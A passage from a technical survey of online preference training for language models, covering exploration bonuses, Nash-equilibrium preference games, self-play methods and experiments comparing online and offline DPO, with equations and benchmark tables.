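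The guarantee assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the new loss. Unlike the loss in the linear DPO problem, this one is not convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimise as β falls. In the two-response example, the derivative of log π(b) with respect to the common response's log-weight at π0 is 1 − π0(b), or about 0.000004 for β = 0.01. A gradient step would therefore barely change the policy, even though exact minimisation reaches π* after one round.

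#### The experiment

Xie and colleagues tested XPO with β = 0.1, using the starting model, prompts and three-round recipe from *RLHF Workflow*. They generated two responses per prompt, while the published final model they compared against was trained using eight.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| DPO, three rounds | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
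| XPO, three rounds | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |
| Final *RLHF Workflow* model | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 |

XPO finished about two points ahead of DPO on both conversation tests and three ahead in mathematics. After the first round it had been slightly behind on all three. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift the conversation scores by 3 to 4 points, so the lead may be due to chance.

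The experiment also differs from the algorithm in the theorem. Both responses came from the current policy, and the bonus applied to those responses instead of reference ones. The coefficient α was 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third. The results therefore provide little evidence about sampling one response from each policy or about using a bonus of the size the theory requires.

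### Which pairs should an optimistic learner compare?

XPO's guarantee removes exp(1/β) but keeps an exponential factor in the range of the rewards. Because the gap shrinks like 1/√T, the number of labels needed grows with the square of exp(2R_max), which is about 55 for a range of 1 and 485 million for a range of 5. Xie and colleagues consider such a factor intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model, where lopsided comparisons carry little information.

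Chen and colleagues dispute this, arguing that the information is lost only if the loop keeps making lopsided comparisons. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, is designed to avoid such comparisons. It periodically replaces the policy that supplies the second response with a better one. It also measures the bonus in win probabilities. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* describes the bonus as the average of σ(−β log(π(b)/π0(b))) over responses from π0. This average cannot exceed 1, while −log π(b) has no upper limit, so making an already improbable response even less likely adds little to the bonus. The number of labels SE-POPO needs is polynomial in the reward range. Chen and colleagues also report that it was more sample-efficient in experiments than methods with earlier bonuses and methods without them.

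Li and Yan (2025) show in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that the exponential factors in the earlier guarantees are real. They argue that a bonus makes policies seek uncertainty, but the loop then compares the wrong responses.

#### When both responses come from the learned policy

The counterexample for VPO has three responses with rewards 1, 0 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, so coverage is not a problem. The calibration policy mostly produces the best response.

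With probability 4/9, the first pair contains only the two bad responses. The label then gives no information about the best response, so the bonus determines its fitted reward. Since the bonus lowers the probability of responses that the calibration policy produces, the fit gives the best response the lowest allowed reward and at least one bad response the highest. The next policy gives the best response a probability below exp(−R_max/β). It then keeps comparing the bad responses with each other and never compares them with the best response, which would test the fitted rewards.

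Li and Yan prove that for every α > 0, the gap remains at least 1/2 for ½ · exp(R_max/β) rounds with probability at least 16%. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. Drawing one response in each pair from π0 would help here, because the best response would then appear in a third of the pairs.

#### When one response comes from π0

The natural correction is to compare the learned policy with the calibration policy, as XPO does. Li and Yan give a counterexample for this too. In it, a poor response has reward 0 and two good ones have rewards R_max and R_max − 2. The reference policy produces each good response with probability only 1/κ and the poor one otherwise.

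In most rounds, the learned policy's response is compared with the poor one and wins. The fit assigns both good responses the highest possible reward, and the policy splits its probability equally between them, since nothing in the data distinguishes the two. For every α, with probability at least 1/64, the gap stays at least 0.01 until the number of rounds reaches the smaller of κ and ½ · exp(R_max).

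The figure of 0.01 is conservative. With R_max = 10 and β = 0.1, the actual loss is 0.93, close to the one-unit difference in reward between the better response and an even mixture. If κ is also at least 11,000, this loss can last for 11,000 rounds. But the judge would prefer the better response 88% of the time in a direct comparison, so a few dozen such labels would be enough to identify it.

This result establishes a weakness in the central sampling scheme, but only when the reference policy is weak. If π0 produces each good response one time in ten, κ is 10 and the theorem applies only to the first ten rounds.

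#### Comparing successive policies

Li and Yan propose to draw one response from π_{t−1} and the other from π_t, and to use the latest policy as the calibration policy in the bonus. As the policy improves, so does its opponent, and the comparisons remain close. For a single prompt with a finite list of responses, they prove a regret bound of order

κ^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

times a polynomial in the number of responses, R_max and log T. (A further term depends on how well π0 agrees with human preferences.) No factor is exponential in R_max or 1/β. For κ = 11,000 and β = 0.1, κ^β is only 2.5.

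Li and Yan's method avoids exponential factors but learns at a slower rate, with an exponent of 1/2 at β = 0, 0.52 at β = 0.1 and 2/3 at β = 1. They conjecture that some slowdown of this kind is inevitable when avoiding exponential factors, and attribute it to a strong penalty constraining learning. With greedy sampling, a strong penalty instead helps by removing the exponential factor and leaving only logarithmic regret. According to the bounds, a developer with β = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1 would be better off with the greedy loop, while Li and Yan's method becomes attractive when β is small and the reward range is large. The paper's theory does not extend to many prompts or neural networks.

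### Do bonuses favour what π0 already covers?

A bonus should most strongly encourage responses that the sampler rarely produces. *General Exploratory Bonus* argues that adding the best achievable value J*(R) to the fit does not do this.

For the usual KL penalty, the proof uses the fact that rewards can be shifted by an arbitrary constant c(x) for each prompt x. Any policy π is optimal for the rewards β log(π/π0) + c(x), and the best achievable value under these rewards is the average of c(x), which doesn't depend on π. The fit can therefore increase the bonus by raising c(x), and the resulting policies are the same as without a bonus.

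The result is worse for some other measures of distance. With the forward KL divergence, which reverses the two policies in the penalty, the bonus becomes the average of log(π/π0) over responses from π0. This average is highest when π equals π0, so the bonus pulls the policy toward π0.

The first result does not apply to VPO as Cen and colleagues define it, because their condition on the average reward removes the freedom to shift the reward. *General Exploratory Bonus* acknowledges that the terms XPO and VPO actually implement satisfy its test for optimism. A bonus passes this test if raising the probability of a response changes the bonus more favourably when π0 produces that response less often. XPO's bonus, −E_π0[log π], passes because its derivative with respect to π(a), −π0(a)/π(a), is less negative when π0(a) is smaller.

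This test is weak because it treats each probability as if training could adjust it separately, although the probabilities must sum to 1. XPO passes the test, but in the three-response example it still did not encourage C as long as B looked perfect.

The paper's own method, GEB, is a family of bonuses that average a decreasing function of π(a|x) over responses from π0. Under the KL penalty, one version uses −π(a|x) and another uses 1/π(a|x). In practice the bonus applies only to rejected responses, so that it does not lower the probability of preferred ones, and it needs no extra sampling. The table gives win rates against the starting model on held-out prompts after three rounds. SELM is another bonus method from 2024, similar to XPO.

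| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

On Llama 3, both XPO and VPO did worse than plain DPO. GEB's lead over DPO is between 1.2 and 2.6 points, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary across repeated runs. On AlpacaEval 2, one of GEB's three versions scored lower than DPO (24.9 against 25.7), and the best scored 28.3.

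The responses also show little sign of broader exploration. The share of distinct four-word sequences, a measure of variety, was 0.842 with DPO and 0.842 to 0.845 with GEB. However, policies trained with GEB did sample more responses that are improbable under π0. The bonus worked best at between a hundredth and a millionth of the size of the main loss, and larger bonuses interfered with learning.

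### Is a bonus worth it for a strong starting model?

The main drawback of these bonuses is that they need tuning. XPO, VPO and GEB each add one term to the loss and need little or no extra generation, but a badly chosen α can make the result worse than using no bonus. The benefit depends on how often π0 already produces good responses.

If a model gives a good answer one time in twenty, about one sampled pair in ten contains a good answer and a worse one, so ordinary sampling finds a good answer almost immediately. Most of the conversation experiments above probably resemble this case. Their starting models had already had supervised fine-tuning, and DPO and the bonus methods differed by one or two points, as we would expect if exploration was not the main difficulty.

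*General Exploratory Bonus* reports a more demanding test. The training set began as 17,000 mathematics problems, minus the 5,000 that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts. The score after training was how often at least one of 16 answers was correct.

| Method | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.8% | 57.8% | 23.2% |
| GEB, three versions | 92.8–93.0% | 64.6–65.8% | 28.2–29.5% |

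The gains of 5 to 8 points on the two harder tests are clearly larger than those in conversation, as the theory predicts. However, the measure favours varied answers, and the comparison does not include XPO or VPO. Every training pair also contained a correct answer, so the model must have been able to find one by sampling.

Dylan Foster, Zakaria Mhammedi and Dhruv Rohatgi study that last condition in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025). They separate the number of labels a learner needs from the amount of computation, assuming it can use the starting model only by sampling from it. Good coverage is not necessary for learning from few labels, but coverage sets a lower limit on the running time of any algorithm. Their method uses computation to generate many responses from the starting model, then selects a small, informative set for labelling. They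 also prove that methods that explore only by changing the policy during training cannot match it in polynomial time.

In the two-response example with β = 0.01, a learner that discards pairs of identical responses before labelling would need only a few labels and no bonus, but it would have to generate about 268,000 responses, on average, to see the rare one once. XPO avoids this search only because it can choose π* from a list of two policies, and no developer has such a list for a language model.

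An exploration bonus is therefore most useful for responses that π0 produces too rarely for ordinary labelling but often enough for sampling to find. If π0 produces such a response once in 10,000 samples, it takes about 5,000 comparisons on a single prompt to get a pair that contrasts it with an ordinary response. A method that directs labels to unusual responses could avoid most of those comparisons. If the rate is one in a trillion, no bonus helps unless the model learns something from other prompts that makes the response more likely. A better starting model or more supervised examples would then help more than any change to the preference loss.

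## What if preferences do not come from a single reward?

Most of the guarantees so far assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a hidden reward. Suppose a judge compares three responses, and A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. No rewards can produce these results, because A's reward would have to be above B's, B's above C's, and C's above A's.

### How cycles arise

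Preferences can form a cycle even when every judge is consistent. Suppose a third of the judges rank the responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A judge picked at random therefore has a two-thirds chance of holding each of these preferences, which together form the cycle above.

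Noise in the judges' choices weakens the cycle. If each judge follows a Bradley-Terry model with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for their first, second and third choices, A beats B with probability (σ(1) + σ(1) + σ(−2))/3, or only about 52.7%.

When preferences form a cycle, the Bradley-Terry fit depends on how often the judge compares each pair. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two comparisons out of three. If all three pairs are equally common, each response wins half of its comparisons and the fitted rewards are equal. If 80% of the comparisons are between A and B and each other pair makes up 10%, the fitted reward for A is 0.56 higher than for B, with C halfway between them. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the resulting policy returns A 94% of the time, even though C usually beats A. More labels in the same proportions would not change this. In an online loop,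 the proportions shift with the policy, so the fitted rewards can keep changing however many labels the judge provides.

### The preference game

In a general preference model, the win probabilities P(a ≻ b | x) and P(b ≻ a | x) only have to add up to 1, so a response has a win probability of 1/2 against itself.

Without a reward, how good a response is depends on what the judge compares it with. The usual solution is to look for a policy that holds its own against every other policy. Ye and colleagues and Wu and colleagues express this as a game between two policies, π and π′, with the payoff

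J(π, π′) = E[P(a ≻ b | x)] − β · E[KL(π ‖ π0)] + β · E[KL(π′ ‖ π0)],

where a comes from π and b from π′. The first player wants J to be high and the second wants it to be low, and both pay a penalty for moving away from π0. Swapping the players changes J to 1 − J, so the game is symmetric and each side can secure a payoff of 1/2.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies such that neither player can gain by changing policy alone. This game has exactly one, and both players use the same policy in it, π*. If the opponent always plays π*, the first player faces the ordinary KL-regularised problem, with the win rate against π* as the reward. The reweighting formula then gives

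π*(a|x) ∝ π0(a|x) · exp(P(a ≻ π* | x)/β),

where P(a ≻ π* | x) is the probability that a beats a response drawn from π*. Because π* appears on both sides, this is an equation to solve, not a direct formula.

For the cycle of A, B and C with a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium returns each response a third of the time for every β. Against the uniform policy, A ties with itself, beats B with probability 2/3 and beats C with probability 1/3, so its win rate is (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2. B and C have the same win rate, and equal win rates leave the reference policy unchanged.

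The equilibrium is less obvious when π0 returns A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. With β = 0.1, the equilibrium policy returns them about 60%, 17% and 22% of the time. C gains because it beats A, the most common response, and B loses because A beats it.

The game's payoff is the win probability, so it differs from the reward problem even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct. For a small reward gap z, the win probability is about 1/2 + z/4, so a game with penalty weight β behaves like a reward problem with penalty weight 4β. For large gaps, the payoff levels off. Raising the win probability from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.009 to the payoff, although it takes 2.3 more units of reward. Ye and colleagues note that using the log-odds of winning as the payoff would recover the reward problem exactly, but they chose the win probability, mostly for historical reasons.

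### The loop with win probabilities

The general-preference loop of Wu and colleagues collects data the same way as their Bradley-Terry loop. It also uses the same maximum likelihood fit, with P(a ≻ b | x) in place of σ of the reward gap. The next policy, π_{t+1}, is the equilibrium of the game defined by the fitted probabilities.

If a preference model has a separate parameter for each pair of responses, its estimate for a pair is the fraction of that pair's comparisons that each response won. Comparisons of A with B and of B with C then provide no information about how A compares with C. For a thousand responses, this model has to estimate 499,500 parameters, while the Bradley-Terry model has to estimate only 999 reward differences. A neural network reduces this disadvantage because the pairs share its parameters.

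The gap of a policy π is now

1/2 − min J(π, π′), taken over all opponents π′.

It measures how far the strongest opponent can push the payoff below a tie. Regret again adds up the gaps of the learned policies.

### Computing the equilibrium

In their simulations, Wu and colleagues solved the game by repeatedly substituting the current policy into the right-hand side of the equilibrium equation. This converged for the values of β they used, between 1/3 and 1, but it can fail to converge when β is smaller. In the symmetric cycle with a uniform reference policy, each repetition multiplies a small deviation from the equilibrium by 0.096/β. With β = 0.05, the deviation almost doubles each time, as the policy shifts toward whichever response beats its current most likely one.

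Mirror descent avoids this by taking smaller steps:

π_{k+1}(a|x) ∝ π_k(a|x)^(1−αβ) · π0(a|x)^(αβ) · exp(α · P(a ≻ π_k | x)).

A step size of α = 1/β gives the repeated substitution above. With β = 0.05 and α = 4, the deviation in the example shrinks by 11% per step instead.

Nash-MD, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes the opponent. It measures each response's win rate against a geometric mixture of the learned and reference policies,

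π̃_k(a|x) ∝ π_k(a|x)^(1−αβ) · π0(a|x)^(αβ),

and multiplies this mixture by exp(α · P(a ≻ π̃_k | x)). The mixture is closer to π0 than π_k is, so it reacts less to the latest change in the policy. In the same example, the deviation shrinks by 14% per step. The drawback is that a constant α generally leads to a policy slightly different from the equilibrium, because the opponent is never quite the learned policy itself. The step size therefore has to decrease over time.

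If α = 1/β, the mixture is the reference policy π0, and the update gives the policy that does best against it. Ye and colleagues interpret identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO, as solving this simpler problem. Comparisons with responses from π0 provide the win rates this problem requires. Finding the equilibrium requires win rates against π*, which a preference model has to infer if every comparison includes a response from π0.

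Self-play methods use the learned policy as its own opponent. Ye's team used a self-play version of IPO, which draws both responses from the current policy, has the preference model label them, and minimises the average of

[ log(π(a⁺|x)/π0(a⁺|x)) − log(π(a⁻|x)/π0(a⁻|x)) − 1/(2β) ]².

For a single pair, averaging over the random label, the loss is lowest when the log-ratio of a exceeds that of b by (P(a ≻ b) − 1/2)/β. When preferences form a cycle, no policy can match these differences for every pair. Minimizing the squared loss averages them over opponents, so log(π(a|x)/π0(a|x)) equals (P(a ≻ π | x) − 1/2)/β plus a constant, which is the equilibrium equation. This requires opponents drawn from π itself, so the method needs new samples as π changes.

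*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three other self-play methods. SPO rewards a response for its win rate against the policy's own samples, and SPPO updates the policy using measured win rates. INPO fits the mirror-descent step with a squared loss on labelled pairs, so it need not estimate a win rate for each response.

### A second policy that seeks uncertainty

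All these methods can compute the equilibrium of a known game, but a learner must also discover the win probabilities. Ye and colleagues' algorithm uses the equilibrium of the fitted game as its first policy. As in GSHF, it chooses the second policy, here called the enhancer, to make the comparison as uncertain as possible, but the uncertainty is in the average win probability instead of a reward gap.

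The squared uncertainties over all rounds add up to at most d, the Eluder dimension for preference models. In 2d rounds, at least one must therefore have a squared uncertainty of 1/2 or less. Since the enhancer is the most uncertain opponent, no other opponent can exploit a much larger error in that round. With T ≥ 2d rounds, N candidate models and batches of

18T · log(2TN/δ)/ε²

labels, at least one of the policies has a gap of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. If d were 10, N a million, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, this would mean 20 batches of about 3 million labels. β does not appear in the bound. Wu's team reads the 1/ε² rate as implying regret of order √T.

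The corresponding offline guarantee requires data that cover π* against every possible opponent, which is demanding. To illustrate how much two models' responses can differ, Ye's team measured the KL divergence between two Gemma chat models, with 7 and 2 billion parameters, and found an average of 456 over 15,000 prompts.

The enhancer has no practical formula for a neural network, so the experiment replaced it with the best of four responses from the learned policy, according to the preference model. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, three rounds of this procedure with self-play IPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 4.6% to 17.7%. Offline IPO reached 9.4% and offline DPO reached 9.3%. The experiment had no online DPO run, so it cannot separate the benefit of the game from the benefit of online collection.

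### Greedy sampling in the game

Wu and colleagues removed the enhancer and proved the first regret bound of order log T for general preferences. Because the strongest opponent changes with the learned policy, they had to add a best-response step to the proof before applying the quadratic formula for the gap.

Let π′ be the strongest opponent of π_t under the true preferences, and let π″ be the best reply to π′. Then

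1/2 = J(π*, π*) ≤ J(π*, π′) ≤ J(π″, π′).

The first inequality holds because no opponent can push π* below 1/2, and the second because π″ is the best reply to π′. The gap of π_t is therefore at most J(π″, π′) − J(π_t, π′). Both terms have the same opponent, so this is the gap in an ordinary reward problem in which the reward of a is P(a ≻ π′). The learned policy is the exact optimum for a different reward, P̂(a ≻ π_t), where P̂ is the fitted model. The gap is thus quadratic in the difference between these two rewards,

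[P̂(a ≻ π_t) − P(a ≻ π_t)] + [P(a ≻ π_t) − P(a ≻ π′)].

The first bracket is an ordinary fitting error, and the second comes from the change of opponent. π_t is the best reply to itself under P̂, and π′ is the best reply to π_t under P, so the two opponents are close whenever P̂ is close to P. The second bracket is then small as well.

To express everything as errors on the pairs that the loop draws, the proof repeatedly uses the bounded ratio between candidate policies and π0. This makes the dependence on β much worse. The theorem states the factor as exp(1/β), but the proof ends with

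(4/β) · exp(3/β) · [(4/β²) · exp(6/β) + 1],

which grows like exp(9/β), apart from powers of β. For β = 1 it is about 130,000, compared with 80 for the corresponding factor in the Bradley-Terry proof. For β = 0.5, the two factors are about 8 billion and 1,200.

### Bilinear preferences

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, avoid the explicit exponential factor by assuming more structure. Each response has a known list of d features, φ(x,a), of length at most 1, and

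P(a ≻ b | x) = σ(φ(x,a)ᵀ Θ φ(x,b)).

The unknown matrix Θ is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows with its columns flips its sign. The probability that a beats b and the probability that b beats a therefore add up to 1.

Two features are enough for a cycle. Place A, B and C at equal angles around a circle and let

Θ = s · [[0, 1], [−1, 0]].

The number inside σ is then s times the sine of the angle from one response to the other. With s = 0.8, each response beats the next with probability 2/3. The same model can also represent a Bradley-Terry reward that is linear in the features, if one feature is constant.

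Their proof of the quadratic bound starts from the fact that any valid preference model predicts a tie when a policy plays against itself. An error in Θ therefore matters, to first order, only to the extent that the learned policy and its strongest opponent differ. The penalty limits that difference. If the gap is X, the distance between the two policies is at most of order √(X/β). With a typical fitting error of e, the gap then satisfies

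X ≤ c₁ · e · √(X/β) + c₂ · e²

for some constants c₁ and c₂. Solving for X gives a gap of order e²(1 + 1/β). The argument needs only that the penalty is strongly convex (it curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic), so the fast rate is not specific to the KL penalty.

The greedy version still needs good data. Lee and colleagues assume that the learner has a sampler ρ whose features have an average square of at least c > 0 in every direction. One response in each pair comes from ρ and the other from the learned policy. Ignoring the constants of the logistic curve, the regret is at most of order

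min( d⁴ (log T)²/(βc), d² · √(T/c) · log T ).

The first term grows only linearly in 1/β, and the second covers the case where β is too small for the penalty to help. Since c can't exceed 1/d, the first term grows at least as fast as d⁵. For a language model whose last hidden layer has 4,096 outputs, d⁵ is about 10¹⁸.

This theorem contains no factor of exp(1/β), although Nan and colleagues list it among the results that still do. Its dependence on c can introduce one, however, if π0 is the only available sampler. In the two-response example of Xie and colleagues, the better response has probability exp(−1/(8β)) under π0, and c equals that probability when each response has its own feature. A sampler that drew each response half the time would give c = 1/2. The bound therefore avoids the exponential only if the developer already has a way to generate the important responses.

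A second algorithm draws both responses from ρ for an initial period, fits Θ, and then plays the resulting equilibrium without further updates. Its regret is of order √(rT/β)/c², where Θ has rank at most 2r. This bound has no explicit factor of d⁴, but 1/c² is still at least d².

### Exploration for self-play

Without such a sampler, self-play can stall in the same way as online DPO. Nan and colleagues construct a problem on which INPO makes no useful progress for a long time. If it collects n pairs in each of T rounds and

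4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · exp(1/(4β)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap stays above a fixed constant in all T rounds. For δ = 0.1, this covers about 6,700 pairs at β = 0.02 and 1.8 billion at β = 0.01.

Their remedy, exploratory Nash preference optimisation (ENPO), has three steps in each round.

1. Draw one response in each pair from an earlier policy and the other from an explorer policy. Estimate the win rate of every response collected so far by comparing it with new responses from the current policy.
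2. Fit the next policy to the mirror-descent step, with an added term that makes the current policy's own responses more likely. XPO's bonus lowers the probability of the responses it applies to, whereas this term keeps the new policy close to the current one.
3. Choose the next explorer. It is the policy under which the new policy could still differ most from some alternative, given how well the existing pairs distinguish the two.

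ENPO works without fitting a preference model or solving the game exactly. Its regret grows as √T, up to logarithms and a measure of the policy class's complexity, and the factor in front grows as 1/β² instead of exponentially.

However, T is the number of rounds, not labels. Round t re-estimates the win rates of all t(t + 1) responses in the collected pairs, using t comparisons for each. The total is about 3,400 labels after 10 rounds and 26 million after 100. In the long run, halving the average gap takes four times as many rounds, and so about 256 times as many labels. The work focused on removing the exponential factor, not on reducing the batch size.

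A variant called BENPO fits a preference model, solves the game exactly, and searches the possible responses to each prompt for informative comparisons. This extra work gives it regret of order d · log(NT/δ)/β, with no exponential factor.

DENPO, a simpler method used for language models, replaces the search for an explorer with an approximate adversary. Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained for three rounds, with 20,000 prompts per round. The table shows averages over three runs.

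| Method | β | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 28.6 | 6.64 | 36.4 |
| XPO | – | 40.8 | 6.91 | 45.3 |
| INPO, default step size | 0.0025 | 45.8 | 6.99 | 50.8 |
| INPO, step size 8 times larger | 0.000625 | 26.8 | 5.38 | 17.7 |
| DENPO, default step size | 0.0025 | 44.3 | 6.93 | 50.7 |
| DENPO, step size 8 times larger | 0.000625 | 47.9 | 7.04 | 55.1 |

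DENPO performed much better than INPO at large step sizes, where INPO ended up below the starting model. At the default step size, INPO was slightly ahead. With each method at its best setting, DENPO led by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard, with standard deviations of up to about 2 points between runs. INPO did best at the smallest step size tested, so a smaller one might have narrowed the gap. This comparison matched the number of prompts but not the computation, although the paper reports that DENPO also leads with equal computation.

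The experiment provides little evidence about the exponential lower bound. With β = 0.0025, exp(1/(4β)) is about 10⁴³, yet INPO improved substantially within three rounds. Responses better than the starting model's were evidently common enough to find without deliberate exploration. The experiment also doesn't test whether INPO can handle cycles, because a reward model supplied the labels, and a single reward always gives a consistent ranking.

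### Is a reward model good enough?

Dong and colleagues chose a reward model over a preference model partly because it ranks responses with less computation. Comparing every pair of n responses with a preference model takes n(n − 1)/2 evaluations, or 120 for 16 responses. Ye and colleagues reduce this to n − 1 with a knockout tournament, but this works reliably only if the preferences contain no cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, whichever response skips the first match wins the tournament.

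The main practical argument for preference models is accuracy. Ye's team trained both kinds of model from the same starting points on the same data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences.

| Starting model | Type | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Reward | 95.0% | 40.8% | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Gemma 2B | Preference | 96.0% | 40.5% | 82.8% | 80.7% |
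| Llama 3 8B | Reward | 99.4% | 65.0% | 87.7% | 87.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Preference | 98.9% | 65.2% | 89.5% | 94.8% |

The preference models are clearly better at reasoning and about equal elsewhere. Cyclic preferences probably don't explain this, since the reasoning pairs cover mathematics and code, where one answer is right and the other wrong. A more plausible explanation is that a preference model takes both responses as input and can check them against each other. A developer could use such a model as the judge and still fit a single reward to its labels.

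Ye and colleagues also see the roughly 70% accuracy of Bradley-Terry models in practice as a sign that these models fit human preferences poorly. But label noise alone could produce the same figure. If every pair of responses had a reward gap of 0.85, even a perfect Bradley-Terry model would predict only 70% of the labels correctly.

Whether the game is worth the extra work therefore depends on how common cycles are in the preferences that developers collect. Ye's team and Lee's team both cite research on human choice, including studies from 1954 and 1969, as evidence that people's preferences can be intransitive. That research shows that cycles exist, but not how often they occur in preferences over a language model's responses.

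Ordinary preference datasets can't easily show whether preferences come from a single reward. A dataset with two responses per prompt can't contain a cycle. With three responses and one label per pair, a cycle appears by chance a quarter of the time when all three are equally good. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two directions of a cycle are equally likely, so evidence against the model has to come from repeated labels that favour one direction. For the cycle with win probabilities of 2/3, about 13 labels per pair would make the imbalance twice its standard error. For the cycle with win probabilities of 52.7% that noisy judges produce, it would take about 450 labels per pair.

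## How much does online collection help in experiments?

In most experiments with language models, online preference training beats offline training. The reason is harder to establish, because the two kinds of run usually differ in several ways at once. An online run trains on responses from the current policy or a recent version of it. It often has more labels, because the judge keeps labeling throughout training. It may also use a different, possibly better, judge, such as a large language model instead of paid annotators.

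Shangmin Guo, Biao Zhang and colleagues introduced online AI feedback (OAIF) in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024). According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), OAIF draws two responses from the current policy, asks a language model to choose the better one, and updates the policy with the loss of DPO, IPO or a similar method. A language model is the judge because human labels throughout training would cost too much. If an OAIF run beats one that learned from a fixed set of human choices, the improvement could come from the responses, the number of labels or the judge, since all three can differ between the runs. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) argues that OAIF's loss functions come from offline methods and suit online training poorly, and it proposes learning from an AI judge's numerical scores.

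### Fresh responses without new human labels

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training that started from the same preference labels. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model, used in place of human raters, relabelled four public datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Offline training applied the IPO loss directly to these labels. For online training, a 770-million-parameter preference model was first trained on the same labels, then used to label pairs of responses from the current policy, for 4,000 steps of 32 pairs. Online training therefore used 128,000 new labels, all from a model trained only on the offline data. Most of the policies also had 770 million parameters.

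The golden model then compared each policy's responses with those of a strong fixed policy on 2,048 prompts. At the same KL divergence from π0, the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths for the offline runs but only one setting for the online ones, so lack of tuning is unlikely to explain why the offline policies did worse.

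They then tested five explanations for the gap. One was that the online policy sees more varied data. To check this, they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the order and trained a new policy on the result. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, so shuffling changed only when the policy saw each pair. The shuffled data helped little, except on general chat, where it came close to online training. The shuffled run had the same labels from the same judge, so neither the extra labels nor the judge can explain most of the gap on the other datasets. Pairs seem to be most useful when the policy being trained could have produced them.

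Better responses did not close the gap either. Offline training improved only slightly on π0 even when both responses in every pair came from the final online policy and the golden model, the best judge available, labelled them. These responses were much better than those the new policy could write at first, but they were too different from what it was producing.

The results count against a third possible explanation, that the separate preference model is more accurate. It did reach 70% to 90% accuracy on its training data, compared with about 70% for an offline policy that ranks pairs by its implied reward. But more accurate offline policies did not write better responses, and the online policies, which wrote the best responses, ranked fewer than half of the fixed pairs correctly.

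The other two explanations concerned the loss function and the size of the policy. With a simpler loss that only imitates the preferred response, the gap remained except on general chat, but shuffled online data now did about as well as online training. The gap was smaller with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters but did not close, and on two of three tasks the shuffled data came closer to matching online training as the policy grew. The variety of the data therefore remains a partial explanation, mainly for the imitation loss and for larger policies, but none of the five explanations accounts for the whole gap.

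*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) supports the main result with DPO. Its reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy, with one extra linear layer, and learned from the same human preferences. The online and offline runs used the same settings and number of gradient steps and differed only in their training pairs. Online DPO produced better summaries of Reddit posts, as judged by GPT-4o across three seeds. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, and improved it more than a second offline pass did.

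The reward model in that experiment had no human information that the offline policy lacked, so it could only apply what it had learned to new responses. The advantage of online systems therefore doesn't come only from the extra human labels that many of them use. This agrees with Song and colleagues' result that fresh, unlabelled responses help to control the KL penalty.

### When are fresh responses useful?

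*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) varied how many responses the policy generated before each series of updates. Each update used 64 responses, so with a batch of 64 they always came from the current policy. A batch of 256 lasted for four updates, and the last update used responses from a policy three updates old. A reward model trained on fixed preference data scored all the responses.

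In one test, the true reward favoured the shortest possible response, which π0 rarely produced, and PPO learned faster with small batches. In another, the best length was the average length in the dataset, which π0 already produced often, and batch size made almost no difference. A third test again favoured short responses but used preference data that overlapped little with π0's responses. Fresh responses gave a larger advantage in this test than in the first.

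The pattern also appeared in a toy problem with ten-token responses and a known reward. Stale responses slowed learning much more when the best response was unlikely under the reference policy. Smaller batches again gave higher rewards on a more realistic task that used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a reward model of human preferences as the final evaluator.

These results fit the theory of coverage, but online sampling can't help with good responses that the policy never produces. Because of this limit, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes online preference optimisation mainly as a way to reshape what the policy already does.

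### How often does the sampler need refreshing?

Semi-online training saves time by refreshing the sampler only once every s updates. Lanchantin and colleagues compared several schedules, each starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and used the reward model Athene-RM-8B to judge open-ended responses. The last four columns of the table give scores from two evaluators, GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o.

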